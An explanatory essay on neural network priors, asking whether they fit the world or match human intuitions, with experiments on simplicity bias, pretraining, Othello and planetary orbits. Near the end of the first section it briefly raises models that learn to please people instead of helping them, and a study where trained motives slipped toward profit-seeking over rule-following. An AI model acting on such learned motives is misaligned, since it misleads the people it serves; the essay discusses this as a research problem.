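# Do neural network priors fit the world or resemble human intuitions, and what follows for learned values?

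## What a prior is, and two claims about it

In machine learning, a learner's prior is its tendency to learn some patterns rather than others that fit its training data equally well. The word comes from Bayesian statistics, where it means the probability of a hypothesis before the data come in. Neural network researchers more often call it "inductive bias". A neural network is a program with many adjustable weights, and training changes them little by little until the program's outputs match a set of examples. The examples never cover every situation the network will later encounter, and the prior determines how it behaves in the situations they don't cover.

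People make two claims about the priors of neural networks, often without separating them. One is that networks tend to learn the patterns that hold in the world. The other is that they tend to learn the patterns a person would have learned from the same examples. Either could be true without the other, and different experiments bear on each.

### Why the data leave the answer open

Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025), in *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?*, imagine telling a learner that the string "1,2 -> 3" is valid and asking which other strings might be. One learner thinks of the number line and guesses "3,4 -> 5". Another guesses "3,4 -> 3", expecting valid strings to share characters with the example. The example doesn't show which guess is right. More examples would rule out some guesses, but Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Which Features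 Matter*, note that any finite set of examples is consistent with infinitely many functions (rules that give an output for every possible input).

The flexibility of neural networks does not remove the difficulty. Mathematicians have proved that networks can approximate practically any function. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) concludes from this that a learner that can fit anything will fit its training data, but also needs a suitable bias to do well on cases it has not seen.

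*Exactness at Inference* (2026) argues that a neural network has a prior even though it learns from data. If a network has more weights than training examples, infinitely many settings of those weights match the training set perfectly but disagree on other inputs. Such networks can fit even randomly assigned labels, so limited capacity does not narrow the choice among these settings. The architecture (how the units connect), the optimizer (the procedure that adjusts the weights), the scale of the random starting weights and the rule for when to stop training do narrow it, and none of these comes from the data. A critic can read and dispute the assumptions built into a hand-written system, but a network's assumptions are spread across many design choices, so researchers mostly have to infer its prior from its behaviour, by training it on ambiguous examples and observing what it does next.

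### The husky on grass

Beth Barnes's *Imitative Generalisation (AKA ‘Learning the Prior’)* (2021), which proposes a way to give networks a more human prior, illustrates the problem with dog photos. A network has to learn to recognise breeds from labelled photos in which every husky is standing on snow. Two rules fit these photos equally well. The first is that a photo shows a husky if its bottom half is mostly white. The second is that it shows a husky if the animal is a large, fluffy dog that looks rather like a wolf. Barnes expects that a network architecture's prior does not favour the second rule. A person's prior does, even if that person knows dogs only in general and has never heard of huskies.

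Bayes' rule makes the role of the prior exact. For two competing hypotheses it reads:

posterior odds = likelihood ratio × prior odds

The prior odds are the probability of the first rule divided by the probability of the second, before the learner sees any photos. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the observed labels if the first rule is true, divided by their probability if the second is. The posterior odds are the odds the learner should give the first rule over the second after seeing the labels.

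In an invented example, the network's prior odds are 9:1 in favour of "white ground" and the person's are 1:99. Both rules predict every label in the collection correctly, so the labels have probability 1 under either rule, the likelihood ratio is 1, and the posterior odds equal the prior odds. After all the training photos, the network's odds are still 9:1 and the person's are still 1:99. Ten thousand more photos of huskies on snow would not change them.

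Suppose the network and the person are now shown a photo of a husky on grass. The rule "white ground" implies that it is not a husky, and the rule "wolf-like dog" implies that it is. If each weights the two rules by their posterior probabilities, the network gives "husky" a probability of 10 per cent and the person gives it 99 per cent, even though both learned from the same evidence.

The husky on grass is an out-of-distribution case, one that differs systematically from the training data. The standard check on a trained network would have missed the problem, because developers usually test on photos held back from the same collection, where every husky also stands on snow. Both rules would classify those photos correctly. A labelled photo of a husky on grass, however, gives strong evidence for one rule over the other. If 2 per cent of labels are wrong, the label "husky" on that photo has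 probability 0.02 under "white ground" and 0.98 under "wolf-like dog". That photo raises the network's confidence in "wolf-like dog" from 10 per cent to about 84 per cent, and a second such photo raises it above 99 per cent.

Two rules can both be consistent with the data even if one fits better. *Concept Generalization in Humans and Large Language Models* (Bazigaran and Sohn, 2025) uses the number game, in which a player sees a few numbers from an unknown concept and judges which other numbers up to 100 belong to it. Given 2 and 8, the concept could be even numbers or powers of two. The range contains fifty even numbers but only six powers of two (counting from 2), so drawing 2 and 8 at random is about seventy times more likely if the concept is powers of two. The likelihood therefore helps decide between the concepts. In the husky case, the competing rules concern only which label goes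 with a given photo, so their likelihoods are equal and the choice depends entirely on the prior.

Bayes' rule is a fair approximation of how at least some networks learn, although real networks do not calculate with it. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023) treats the prior as the chance that randomly chosen weights produce a given function, applies Bayes' rule, and compares the result with what ordinary training reaches over 1,000 random starts and training sets. The Bayesian calculation captured the dominant behaviour, measured by the complexity of the learned functions. On this reading, odds of 9:1 mean that about nine in ten networks, trained on the same photos from different random starts, would sort by the ground.

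### Fit and resemblance

The fit claim is that a network's prior favours the patterns that hold in the data-generating process, meaning whatever in the world produced the training data and will produce the new cases. We can test it by collecting new cases from that process, especially ones where patterns that fit the training data make different predictions, and scoring the network's predictions against the true outcomes.

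The resemblance claim is that a network's prior favours the patterns that people would favour from the same data. To test this, researchers can give people and networks the same ambiguous examples, ask both about cases where the candidate patterns give different answers, and count how often their responses match. The standard for comparison is how often two people agree with each other. Clear cases are of little use because any two accurate learners agree on them. The questions don't need to have correct answers.

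Tamkin, Handa and colleagues (2022) ran a test of this kind in *Task Ambiguity in Humans and Language Models*. Each sentence had two features that could decide its label. For example, "Paul Atreides may not be in the film studio" contains both a proper noun and a negation. Participants saw one labelled example of each class and an instruction with the relevant category blanked out, and then had to label a third sentence. On most features, people scored about 50 per cent, no better than guessing. When the hidden feature was negation, people were right every time, but the language models of 2022 were not. Nothing in the task indicated that negation was the right feature. Tamkin and colleagues suggest that people may have a bias that makes negation stand out.

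*Curriculum unlearning in humans and neural networks* (2026) uses a newer design that matches the learners more closely. In it, 207 people learned to sort pictures of eight bugs by body pattern, antennae and wings. A rule about one feature sorted six of the eight correctly. The experimenters trained a separate small network on each person's sequence of 240 trials. Both people and networks showed a bias towards simple rules. Because each person and the matching network had the same data in the same order, a difference between them has to come from the learners themselves.

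Researchers can also quantify a prior. Bazigaran and Sohn fitted a Bayesian model to answers in the number game and estimated how much weight each player gave, before seeing any numbers, to mathematical rules rather than ranges of neighbouring numbers. The weight on rules was 0.9 for people and 1 for o1-mini, an older OpenAI model.

The two claims give four combinations, here with invented examples:

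| | The prior resembles people's | The prior does not resemble people's |
|---|---|---|
| **The prior fits the world** | Every husky in the photos is on snow. Network and people both learn "wolf-like dog", and both recognise a husky on grass. | Poisonous mushrooms in the photos have red caps and a faint gill texture. People learn the caps, the network learns the texture. The poison causes the texture, so the network also catches the brown poisonous ones. |
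| **The prior does not fit the world** | In every trial the heavy objects sank and the light ones floated. Network and people both learn "heavy things sink". Then a heavy log floats. | Every husky in the photos is on snow. The network learns "white ground", which no person would, and misses the husky on grass. |

Discussions of the subject tend to focus on the two husky cells, where the prior either fits the world and resembles human intuitions or does neither. The mushroom and log cases show why evidence for one claim cannot replace evidence for the other. Someone who judged networks only by accuracy would favour the mushroom network, whose reasoning its users would not recognise, and someone who judged only by agreement with human intuitions would favour the network that is wrong about the log.

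The philosopher Nelson Goodman's "new riddle of induction" gives a reason to doubt that a prior fits the world just because it resembles human intuitions. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Nelson Goodman* explains, suppose that every emerald examined before some time *t* was green. Call a thing "grue" if it was examined before *t* and is green, or if it was not examined before *t* and is blue. Every emerald examined before *t* was then also grue, so the same observations support two incompatible predictions about the first emerald examined after *t*, that it will be green and that it will be blue. We can't dismiss "grue" as contrived just because its definition mentions a time, since speakers of a language with "grue" and its mirror image "bleen" as basic words would need to mention a time to define "green".

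Goodman chose "green" because people have used it far more often in past predictions. This human standard describes how people choose between patterns, but it gives no independent reason to think that the next emerald will be green. The fit claim needs such a reason, and it must be about the actual world, because the No Free Lunch theorems show that no prior does better than the rest across all possible worlds.

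### Untrained and pretrained priors

It also matters which prior is meant. The untrained prior is the preference a model has before seeing any data, which comes from its architecture, starting weights and optimizer. The pretrained prior is the preference a model brings to new training after learning from a large body of data, mostly human text or images. Most systems now in use get their final behaviour from fine-tuning, a shorter round of training after pretraining, so the pretrained prior is usually the relevant one for them. Griffiths and colleagues conclude that its biases can be entirely different from those of a network trained from scratch.

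The clearest demonstration is still by Warstadt and colleagues, who pretrained versions of RoBERTa, an English language model, on 1 million, 10 million, 100 million and 1 billion words. They also included the public version, which was trained on about 30 billion. They then fine-tuned each model to sort sentences into two classes, using examples that fit both a linguistic rule, such as whether the main verb ends in "-ing", and a superficial one, such as whether the sentence contains the word "the". To find out which rule each model had learned, they tested it on sentences where the two rules gave different answers.

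Without any disambiguating examples, only the 30-billion-word model favoured the linguistic rules with some consistency, and even it often relied on surface features. Replacing a small share of the ambiguous examples with disambiguating ones led most of the other models to switch to the linguistic rules, and models pretrained on more text needed a smaller share. The billion-word models switched somewhere between 0.1 and 0.3 per cent, those with 10 or 100 million words between 0.3 and 1 per cent, and the million-word models never fully did. Most of the models could already detect the linguistic features when a task left no alternative, and more pretraining text mainly increased their tendency to use them. The 30-billion-word model was also pretrained on more varied text than the rest, so quantity may not fully explain its lead.

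Anguita, Locatello and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning*, work out how this can happen in a very simple network that computes a weighted sum of its input features. Many weightings fit the fine-tuning data exactly, and training picks the one with the lowest total penalty. Each feature's penalty grows with how heavily the network uses it. Pretraining lowers the penalty for using features that mattered in pretraining, so fine-tuning tends towards solutions that reuse them. The size of the effect depends on the scale of the starting weights, and in two of the theory's four regimes, pretraining has no influence on which solution training picks.

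A result about one kind of prior therefore does not carry over to the other. The bug-sorting networks were trained from scratch, so anything they share with people did not come from human writing. A large language model was trained on an enormous amount of human writing and may have learned human habits of generalization from it, including mistaken ones. It may also have learned regularities of the world that few people notice. Pretraining could strengthen the case for either claim, or for both.

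The same ambiguity arises when developers train a model's motives. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on choices that fit rule-following and profit-seeking equally well. When the two motives later conflicted, the documents a model had been trained on before fine-tuning largely determined which one it showed.

Paul Christiano, then a researcher at OpenAI, argued in 2020 that the mismatch between the priors of networks and those of people is a safety problem as well as a source of errors. The problem is hardest for values. Anyone can test the "white ground" rule by photographing a husky on grass, because the animal's breed determines the right answer. But if a model has learned to please people when its developers meant it to help them, no observation of the world will show that helping was the correct pattern, because only people's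 intentions made it correct.

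## What untrained networks prefer, and how well it fits the world

### No Free Lunch

The No Free Lunch theorems, which David Wolpert and others proved in the 1990s, describe what happens to a learner that has no prior. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* gives a version that can be proved by counting. If a function assigns one of *k* outputs to each of *n* inputs, and a learner has seen the correct outputs for *m* of those inputs, then k^(n−m) possible functions agree with what it has seen. For any unseen input, exactly k^(n−m−1) of these functions give each possible output. The data have therefore ruled out many functions without favoring any output for an unseen input.

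The paper's worked example sets *n* and *k* to 19, so the unknown function turns each whole number from 0 to 18 into a number in the same range. The learner sees that 4 goes to 4, 8 goes to 8 and 11 goes to 11, and has to predict where 0 goes. About 288 quintillion functions (19^16) fit these observations, and about 15 quintillion of them (19^15) send 0 to any given number in the range. A learner that starts by treating all functions as equally likely would therefore still give each of the 19 possible answers a probability of 1/19, as it did before it saw any data.

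Most people would guess that the function returns its input, f₁(x) = x, so that 0 goes to 0. A rival is

f₂(x) = x + (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11),

in arithmetic that wraps around to 0 after 18. The added product is zero at 4, 8 and 11, so f₂ also fits all three observations, but it sends 0 to 9.

Statistical theory gives a reason to choose a small family of functions, but no way to tell which small family contains the truth. If a learner chooses from a small family and finds a function that fits the training data, that function will probably do about as well on new data from the same source. This partly supports the natural objection that f₂ comes from a family of curves flexible enough to fit almost anything, since this arithmetic has 130,321 polynomials of degree three or less and only 361 straight lines. But f₂ also belongs to a family of only 361, the cubics that begin x³ − 4x². Although someone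 built that family around f₂, a learner that had settled on it before seeing any data would have the same guarantee as one that had settled on straight lines.

The past success of straight lines does not show that they will work on the next problem, because the same counting applies to problems as well. If each past problem counts as one observation, the problems solved so far leave every possible next problem equally open. Natural selection can strengthen a useful bias that a population already has, but it cannot create one in a population that has none. Suppose an infinite population contains creatures that each compute one of the functions on 19 numbers, with all functions equally common, and a creature survives each day only if it gives the right output for that day's input. After three days with the inputs 4, 8 and 11, all the survivors get those three right, but only one in 19 will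 get a new input right on the fourth day.

So a network that generalizes well must have a prior that suits the problems it is given. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases*, argue that this is less of an obstacle than it sounds, because the theorem averages over problems that hardly ever come up. Their argument uses Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given piece of data. At most 1 in 512 random strings of bits has a description at least ten bits shorter than the string itself. But when Goldblum and colleagues used trained networks to compress the labels of real tabular and image datasets, most of the results were far smaller than a plain list of the labels, which would be practically impossible if the labels were random. If most real problems have short solutions,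 a learner that prefers short solutions will do better than chance.

### Measuring the prior

Researchers can check directly whether networks have this preference before training. They give a network random weights, record which function it computes, and repeat this many times.

Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, sampled random weights for a network with seven binary inputs, two hidden layers of 40 units and one binary output. The inputs have 128 possible combinations, so each function can be written as a string of 128 zeros and ones, and there are 2^128 such functions, about 3 × 10^38. The network can express almost all of them. Some functions came up repeatedly in samples of up to ten billion weight settings, whereas if random weights produced every function equally often, the same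 one would essentially never appear twice in any feasible sample. The researchers extended the curve fitted to the observed frequencies and estimated that the most and least likely functions differ in probability by about 39 orders of magnitude. The choice of weight distribution made very little difference.

The likely functions were simple ones. The relationship follows a bound from algorithmic information theory, the branch of mathematics that deals with the lengths of programs:

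P(f) ≤ 2^(−aK(f) + b)

P(f), the untrained network's prior for the function *f*, is the probability that random weights produce *f*. K(f) is the complexity of *f*. No program can compute true Kolmogorov complexity, so Valle Pérez and colleagues estimated it with a measure based on Lempel-Ziv compression, the kind of method that zip files use, applied to the function's 128 outputs. A function that always outputs 0 scores very low, and one whose outputs follow no pattern scores high. The constants *a* and *b* depend on the network but not on the function. *a* sets how steeply the ceiling on P(f) falls as complexity rises, and *b* moves the whole ceiling up or down. If *a* is 1, a function ten units more complex has a ceiling about a thousand times lower.

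The bound is only an upper limit, so a simple function can still be rare. The theory behind it implies that any bias will be toward simple functions, but it doesn't prove that a particular network is biased, which is why the sampling was necessary. All the functions that appeared often in the samples had low complexity. The result also held for other measures of complexity, such as the size of the smallest logical formula that expresses the function. These measures agree only roughly, and Valle Pérez and colleagues leave open which one best captures the regularities of the real world.

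Larger networks show a similar pattern. When the same researchers gave random weights to a four-layer image network and had it label 1,000 photos, simpler labellings were more probable. Goldblum and colleagues found that language models with random weights favour simple continuations of number sequences.

### Weakening the bias

These measurements show that networks prefer simple functions and, separately, that they generalize well. Testing whether the preference explains the generalization requires changing the preference and measuring how generalization changes. That was hard in 2018 because the preference barely changes in the usual kind of network.

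*Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, in the version published in *Nature Communications* in January 2025, varied the strength of the simplicity bias by changing the activation function, the fixed curve through which each unit passes the weighted sum of its inputs. The most common one, ReLU, turns negative sums into zero and leaves positive sums alone. With tanh, an S-shaped curve, the simplicity bias weakens as the spread of the starting weights grows. The researchers varied that spread from 1 to 8 in a ten-layer network with the same seven inputs. They trained each network on 64 of the 128 input combinations until it made no mistakes, then tested it on the other 64. About 2 × 10^19 functions fit any given set of 64 training labels.

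On simple targets, the networks with the weaker bias did much worse. They usually learned functions more complex than the target, while the strongly biased networks usually learned slightly simpler ones. The gap narrowed as the targets became more complex, and on very complex targets both kinds of network did badly. A learner that picks at random among all the functions that fit the training data, included for comparison, did no better than chance, as No Free Lunch implies.

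Even in the weakly biased network, the simplest functions were about 10^25 times as likely as the average function. This bias was still too weak, because the number of functions with complexity *K* grows like 2^K. In the strongly biased network, the probability of each function falls at about the same rate, like 2^(−K), so random weights are about as likely to give a simple function as a complex one. If the probability instead fell like 2^(−0.8K), functions of complexity 120 would together be about a million times as likely as functions of complexity 20. Training would then start from a prior weighted toward complex functions that fit the data, and in the experiment it did not overcome that.

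The same framework measures how well a prior fits a dataset by the probability that random weights reproduce all the training labels. The higher this probability, the lower the error to expect on new cases, which is roughly at most ln(1/P)/m, where *P* is the probability and *m* is the number of training examples. A prior that treats all functions alike gives any 64 yes-or-no labels a probability of 2^(−64), so the bound is 69 per cent. This is useless, because guessing is wrong only half the time. A prior that gave the same labels a probability of 2^(−10) would lower the bound to about 11 per cent.

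Tests on standard image collections gave similar results. In networks trained on 1,000 handwritten digits or 5,000 small photos, settings that weaken the simplicity bias also raised the error rate. Scrambling a quarter or half of the digit labels, which makes the target more complex, removed much of the more biased networks' advantage. The researchers could not make the bias much stronger than normal, so the experiments do not show whether the normal strength is best. The experiments address why large networks generalize at all. Differences between good networks, including much of the progress in language models, probably come more from other biases, such as those of the optimizer.

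Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor*, object to how many researchers use such findings. Classical theorems show that when a learner chooses from a small family of functions, a good fit to the training data is a reliable sign of good generalization. The newer explanations appeal instead to the simplicity of the single function that training finds, and no theorem connects that kind of simplicity to good generalization. Sterkenburg and colleagues argue that the word "simplicity" makes a substantial assumption about the world look like the familiar principle of Occam's razor.

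The Boolean experiment supports this. The bias helped when the target was simple and was of little use when the target was complex, so the explanation works only if real problems resemble the simple targets. The error bound in terms of *P* is lower for any prior that makes the actual labels likely, whether or not that prior favors simplicity. Whether the simplicity bias of networks fits the world therefore depends on what the world is like, and the answer may differ from one part of it to another.

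### Where the bias helps and where it hurts

Goldblum and colleagues offer evidence that an architecture designed for one domain has preferences that are useful in others. They took tables of data on subjects such as advertising clicks and airline delays, turned each row into a small image with one pixel per column, and trained networks designed for photographs on these images. The networks generalized even though the tables have no spatial structure for them to exploit. Error bounds calculated from how far the trained networks could be compressed accounted for most of their performance.

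A stricter test than beating chance is whether another prior would do better still. Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, looked for such a prior by learning the activation function. They defined it by about 50 points joined by straight lines, which can form a smooth curve, a wave or a sudden step. An inner loop trained a network with the current curve, and an outer loop adjusted the curve to improve accuracy on held-out data. They then trained new networks from scratch with the finished curve, so any improvement that remained came from a better prior.

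On four standard image datasets, the search found almost nothing to improve. Starting from ReLU, it ended up close to GeLU, a smoothed version of ReLU already in wide use. The researchers' explanation is that standard designs suit image tasks because the field developed them by trial and error, largely on those tasks.

ReLU networks did worse than on ordinary classification when Teney and colleagues used the same images but had the networks output the class as a number, so that a picture of a seven should produce the value 7. The learned curves now brought clear gains. Networks that computed more complex functions were also more accurate, which was not the case for classification. So the best strength of simplicity bias depends on the form of the answer, even when the images are the same.

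Standard networks were also weak on tables, although Goldblum and colleagues beat chance on them. Across 16 real datasets, these networks generally did worse than decision trees, an older method that splits the data by a series of yes-or-no questions. In a table, a small change in an input can go with a sharp change in the outcome. For instance, a shop's sales might collapse between Saturday and Sunday, even if the days are numbered 6 and 7. Networks with a strong simplicity bias tend to smooth over such jumps. Learned activation functions closed the gap, and separate learned curves for each column sometimes put the networks ahead. The best level of complexity varied from table to table, and the standard simplicity bias did well on some of them.

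The biggest differences came on 22 small algorithmic tasks, most of them forms of arithmetic. An activation function tuned on all of them together reached an average accuracy of 61.5 per cent, against 19.9 per cent for ReLU. On one of these tasks, modular addition, the tuned network also learned about ten times faster. Standard networks often show "grokking" here, fitting the training data long before they start to get new cases right. The tuned networks hardly showed this delay, which suggests that it comes from a mismatch between prior and task. Teney and colleagues also trace some shortcut learning to the simplicity bias, since a network that prefers simple functions will pick the easier of two predictive features.

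These experiments used small, plain networks, and the search for a better prior used data from the same task. They show that better priors exist, but not that anyone could have picked them out beforehand. Complexity was also only part of what mattered, since on one image collection, networks with different activation functions had different accuracies at the same level of complexity.

Most current language models use the same architecture, the transformer, for prose, code and mathematics. In *Can Transformers Really Do It All?*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2026) applied a similar method to the transformer, tuning its activation functions to one task and then training the resulting design on others. The gains on algorithmic tasks were large. After tuning, a small transformer learned four-digit addition two to three times faster. On sequence copying, a standard transformer trained on sequences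 of up to ten symbols failed completely on much longer ones. A variant built for longer sequences did better after tuning but still did not solve the task, and the tuning itself had used sequences of up to 15 symbols.

These gains rarely carried over to other tasks. A design tuned to one algorithmic task was usually the best for that task, but many of the tuned designs did worse than a standard transformer on the rest. Designs tuned to one kind of text or code worked about equally well on the others, though for a collection of children's stories, tuning usually raised next-word prediction accuracy by less than one percentage point. The standard transformer seems close to the best available design for language but far from the best for arithmetic.

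In November, Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2026) reported results from over 6,000 small language models in *Language Models Can Benefit from Domain-Specific Inductive Biases*. The models had 40 to 120 million weights, and the seven datasets covered natural language, computer code and school mathematics. Tuning the models' design improved results on all seven. The designs tuned to natural language helped with language and code and did about as well as the standard transformer on mathematics. Those tuned to mathematics did worse than the standard transformer on language and code, and most did not transfer well between types of mathematics question. Tuning added 1.3 percentage points of accuracy for a model that had to answer all 56 types, and often 3.5 to 7.5 points for models that specialised in one type.

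To check whether the tuning had picked up only something superficial, such as the size of the vocabulary, the researchers also tuned activation functions on text with its words in random order. The resulting designs worked very poorly, so the useful ones must reflect the structure of the data. In another test, which comes close to observing the untrained prior directly, the researchers left nearly all of a small model at its random starting weights and trained only the parts that convert symbols into numbers and back. On mathematics questions, the standard design reached 22.3 per cent accuracy and the tuned one 39.5 per cent. Only 128 numbers, which describe the shapes of two curves, carried over from the tuning, yet they made the random layers far more useful for the task.

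The largest models in use have thousands of times more weights, and Teney and colleagues leave open whether the benefits would persist at that scale. More data can make up for a badly suited prior, but only where the data distinguish between the candidate functions.

### Simple in which language?

The length of a function's description depends on the language used to describe it, although the discussion so far has treated simplicity as a property of the function alone. Any prior can be described as a preference for simplicity, because there is always a code that gives the shortest code words to the most probable hypotheses. The standard construction gives a hypothesis with probability *p* a code word of log₂(1/p) bits, rounded up.

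The husky example shows how little this rules out. In the code that matches the network's odds of 9:1, "white ground" takes 1 bit and "wolf-like dog" takes 4. In the code that matches the person's odds of 1:99, "white ground" takes 7 bits and "wolf-like dog" takes 1. The network and the person each prefer the rule that is simpler in their own code, yet they classify the husky on grass differently. So a simplicity bias that networks share with people would not by itself secure shared values. Goodman's "grue" raises the same difficulty, because it is a short word only in some languages.

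The measurements on untrained networks are still informative. Lempel-Ziv compression was not designed to match the biases of neural networks, and the functions that random weights produce most often could have turned out to be complex by that measure. They turned out to be simple, which is a real discovery about networks. But the result depends partly on the choice of measure. For example, the complexity score depends on the order in which the 128 inputs are listed, and a strange enough order would make some simple functions look complex.

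The difficulty is more serious for the fit claim. Goldblum and colleagues hold that networks generalize because real data tend to have low complexity and networks favour low-complexity solutions. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* does not dispute this, but asks what standard complexity is measured against and why that standard should continue to work. Citing the datasets on which it has worked so far is an argument from past success, so the counting argument about past and future problems applies in full.

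### Simple relative to what is already known

The paper's answer starts from Solomonoff induction, an idealised method of prediction that Ray Solomonoff proposed in 1964. It treats every possible computer program as a predictor and gives each a starting weight that halves with each extra bit of length. Its forecast is the weighted average of all the programs' forecasts, and programs that predict badly count for less as data come in.

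Solomonoff induction has a strong guarantee: its total prediction loss exceeds that of any single program by at most about the program's length in bits. The loss on each forecast is the negative base-2 logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened, so giving the true outcome a probability of one half means a loss of one bit. If a 1,000-bit program predicts the data well, Solomonoff induction loses at most about 1,000 bits more, whether there are a thousand observations or a billion.

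It has two well-known problems. First, no computer can carry it out, because no general procedure can determine what every program will do. Second, program length depends on the programming language, so the guarantee may be weak when the comparison is with a specialised method. For example, a forecaster that relies on a large scientific database would be an extremely long program if the whole database had to be written into it.

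*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* measures description length relative to an "information vantage point", which is everything the learner can already look up. The text of *Hamlet* takes a long description for someone who has to spell it out. A one-line download command is enough for someone with an internet connection, and the words "Text of Hamlet" are enough for someone who knows the play by heart. A pattern counts as simple for a learner if a short instruction can reach it from what the learner already has. In practice, this also settles the choice of language, because the learner can reach any language it has access to with a short instruction.

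The central theorem bounds how much better another predictor could do:

extra loss ≤ information about the data that the other predictor's code contains and the vantage point lacks

This holds up to a small constant, so a predictor can beat Solomonoff induction by a wide margin only if someone has built facts about the answers into it. The paper also proves that no short program can create such facts, even with random numbers. In the example with 19 numbers, it is easy to write a learner that settles on f₁ after seeing only that 4 goes to 4. A learner that settled on f₂ at that point would need information in its code equivalent to observations it has not yet made. So f₁ and f₂ differ in a way that does not depend on f₁ feeling more natural.

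The theorem guarantees that no method the learner could realistically have used instead would have done much better, but the paper states explicitly that the predictions may still be incorrect. This is weaker than the claim that the prior fits the world. A learner raised among speakers of "grue" would have a vantage point from which "grue" is easy to reach. The theorem would hold for that learner too, yet the learner's predictions about emeralds would be wrong. How well a prior fits the world therefore depends on how much information about the world the vantage point already contains. Several philosophers and computer scientists, including Sterkenburg and Herrmann, also dispute that Solomonoff induction is the right standard for inductive reasoning.

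We don't know how closely real networks approach this ideal. Mathematicians have proved that in wide networks, an unexpectedly large share of possible weight settings compute functions that much narrower networks could also compute. This is similar to a preference for short programs, but not the same. Nobody has shown that the preference for small networks extends to short programs in general, or how much of it remains after ordinary training.

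On this account, an untrained network's vantage point consists of little more than the basic operations that its architecture makes easy. That is enough to explain a preference that suits photographs and prose fairly well and arithmetic badly. A pretrained network starts from a much richer vantage point, since its weights already carry information from its training data.

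## Whether pretrained models capture the process behind their data

A model can predict its data well without learning what produces them. In the seventeenth century, Johannes Kepler worked out that planets move in ellipses, which let astronomers predict their positions almost perfectly. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses with his law of gravity. Astronomers could also use the law to work out things the ellipses alone couldn't tell them, such as how strongly the sun pulls on each planet. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a network that learns to predict orbits also learns the law behind them.

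### The inductive bias probe

The inductive bias probe infers a network's prior from the functions the network tends to learn from a few examples. A model that has learned how some part of the world works should, when trained on a new task, tend to learn functions consistent with how that part works.

The board game Othello is the simplest case. Players take turns placing tiles on 64 squares, and different orders of moves can lead to the same board. The researchers first train a network on records of games to predict the next move. Then they give each board a random label, 0 or 1, fine-tune the network on 100 labelled move sequences, and record the labels it predicts for other sequences. They repeat this 100 times with fresh labels. The probe measures how often the network gives the same label to two sequences that lead to the same board, and how often it gives different labels to sequences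 that lead to different boards. On both scales, 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing. The probe doesn't measure accuracy because an unseen board has no correct label.

Vafa and colleagues trained five types of network on 20 million games. Although the move that each network rated most likely was legal more than 99 per cent of the time, the probe results suggested that the networks were not keeping track of the board. The transformer scored 0.70 for treating identical boards alike and 0.62 for telling different boards apart. A transformer given the same fine-tuning from random starting weights scored 0.71 and 0.84. By this measure, training on the games did not make the transformer's prior fit the board any better.

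The pretrained networks tended to confuse boards that allow the same next moves. A network can pick a legal move without telling such boards apart. The transformer scored 0.63 at distinguishing boards when their legal moves differed, but only 0.46 when they were the same.

Random labels are a harsh test, though. When the new task was to judge which colour had more tiles on the board, the pretrained transformer was right 96 per cent of the time, compared with 75 per cent for the one without pretraining. So pretraining had taught the network a good deal about the board that was useful for sensible questions, even if it did not help with random labels.

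### Planetary orbits

For the main experiment, the researchers used Newton's laws to simulate 10 million solar systems with one to ten planets each, and recorded the planets' positions at regular intervals. They trained a transformer with 109 million weights to predict the next position. On solar systems it had not seen, it accounted for over 99.99 per cent of the variation in positions. Its squared error one step ahead was about 6,000 times smaller than the error from assuming that the planets don't move.

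This model easily satisfies the fit claim if the claim covers only new cases of the same task. The probe tests new tasks that depend on the same process. In Newton's mechanics, the state of a solar system consists of the masses, relative positions and relative velocities of its bodies. The researchers made 100 small datasets in which the number to predict was a simple function of that state, and fine-tuned the transformer on each. It often made similar predictions for systems in very different states, and different predictions for systems in nearly the same state.

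They then had the transformer predict the force itself. Newton's law is

F ∝ m₁m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and the sun, and r is the distance between them. The researchers fine-tuned the transformer on our own solar system, giving it the true force at 1 per cent of the points, and its predictions for the other points were poor. They also fine-tuned it on about 10,000 simulated systems and ran a symbolic regression on its predictions, which is a computer search for a formula that matches a set of numbers. Five random samples of predictions produced five different formulas, none of them close to Newton's. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)), and three of the five did not contain the distance at all. The data were not to blame. A simple method that had access to the true state, and looked up the two most similar known cases, made predictions from which the same search recovered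 Newton's law all five times.

Vafa and colleagues conclude that the transformer behaves as if it used a different law for each sample. But the five samples came from one test set, so the formulas may differ only because no compact formula describes the predictions. Either way, the predictions do not follow Newton's law.

A planet's own mass affects the force on it but hardly affects its orbit, so a network that sees only positions cannot work out the mass. The researchers largely allowed for this possible unfairness. For our solar system, they rescaled the forces so that the largest in each sequence was 1, which removes the effect of mass. For the simulated systems, they revealed the true force at two points of each test orbit, along which the masses stay fixed and only the distance changes. A second transformer, trained on pairs of bodies with masses from the same range, also failed. The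 formula recovered from its predictions had the force falling off exponentially with distance.

The researchers also ran a small test on three language models from mid-2025: o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model received 450 positions from each of five solar systems, with the true force at ten of them, and had to predict the remaining forces. The prompt did not mention that the numbers were forces. Most of the predictions were poor, although Newton's law must have appeared many times in all three models' training text. The result may not hold for the much stronger models of late 2026, but it shows that a model can have a law in its training data and still not apply it to an unlabelled column of numbers.

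### Ellipses or forces

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) traced part of the failure to how the transformer's data was encoded. Vafa and colleagues had cut each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated every bin as a separate symbol, like a word. At the start of training, two neighbouring bins are as unrelated as any two words, so the network has to learn from the data which positions are close together, and it had learned this only roughly. When Liu and colleagues used a weighted sum to read the coordinates off the network's representations of the symbols, they recovered 86 per cent of the variation, and a circular orbit came out as four fuzzy clouds. A network that represents positions this poorly can hardly compute a force that depends on distance.

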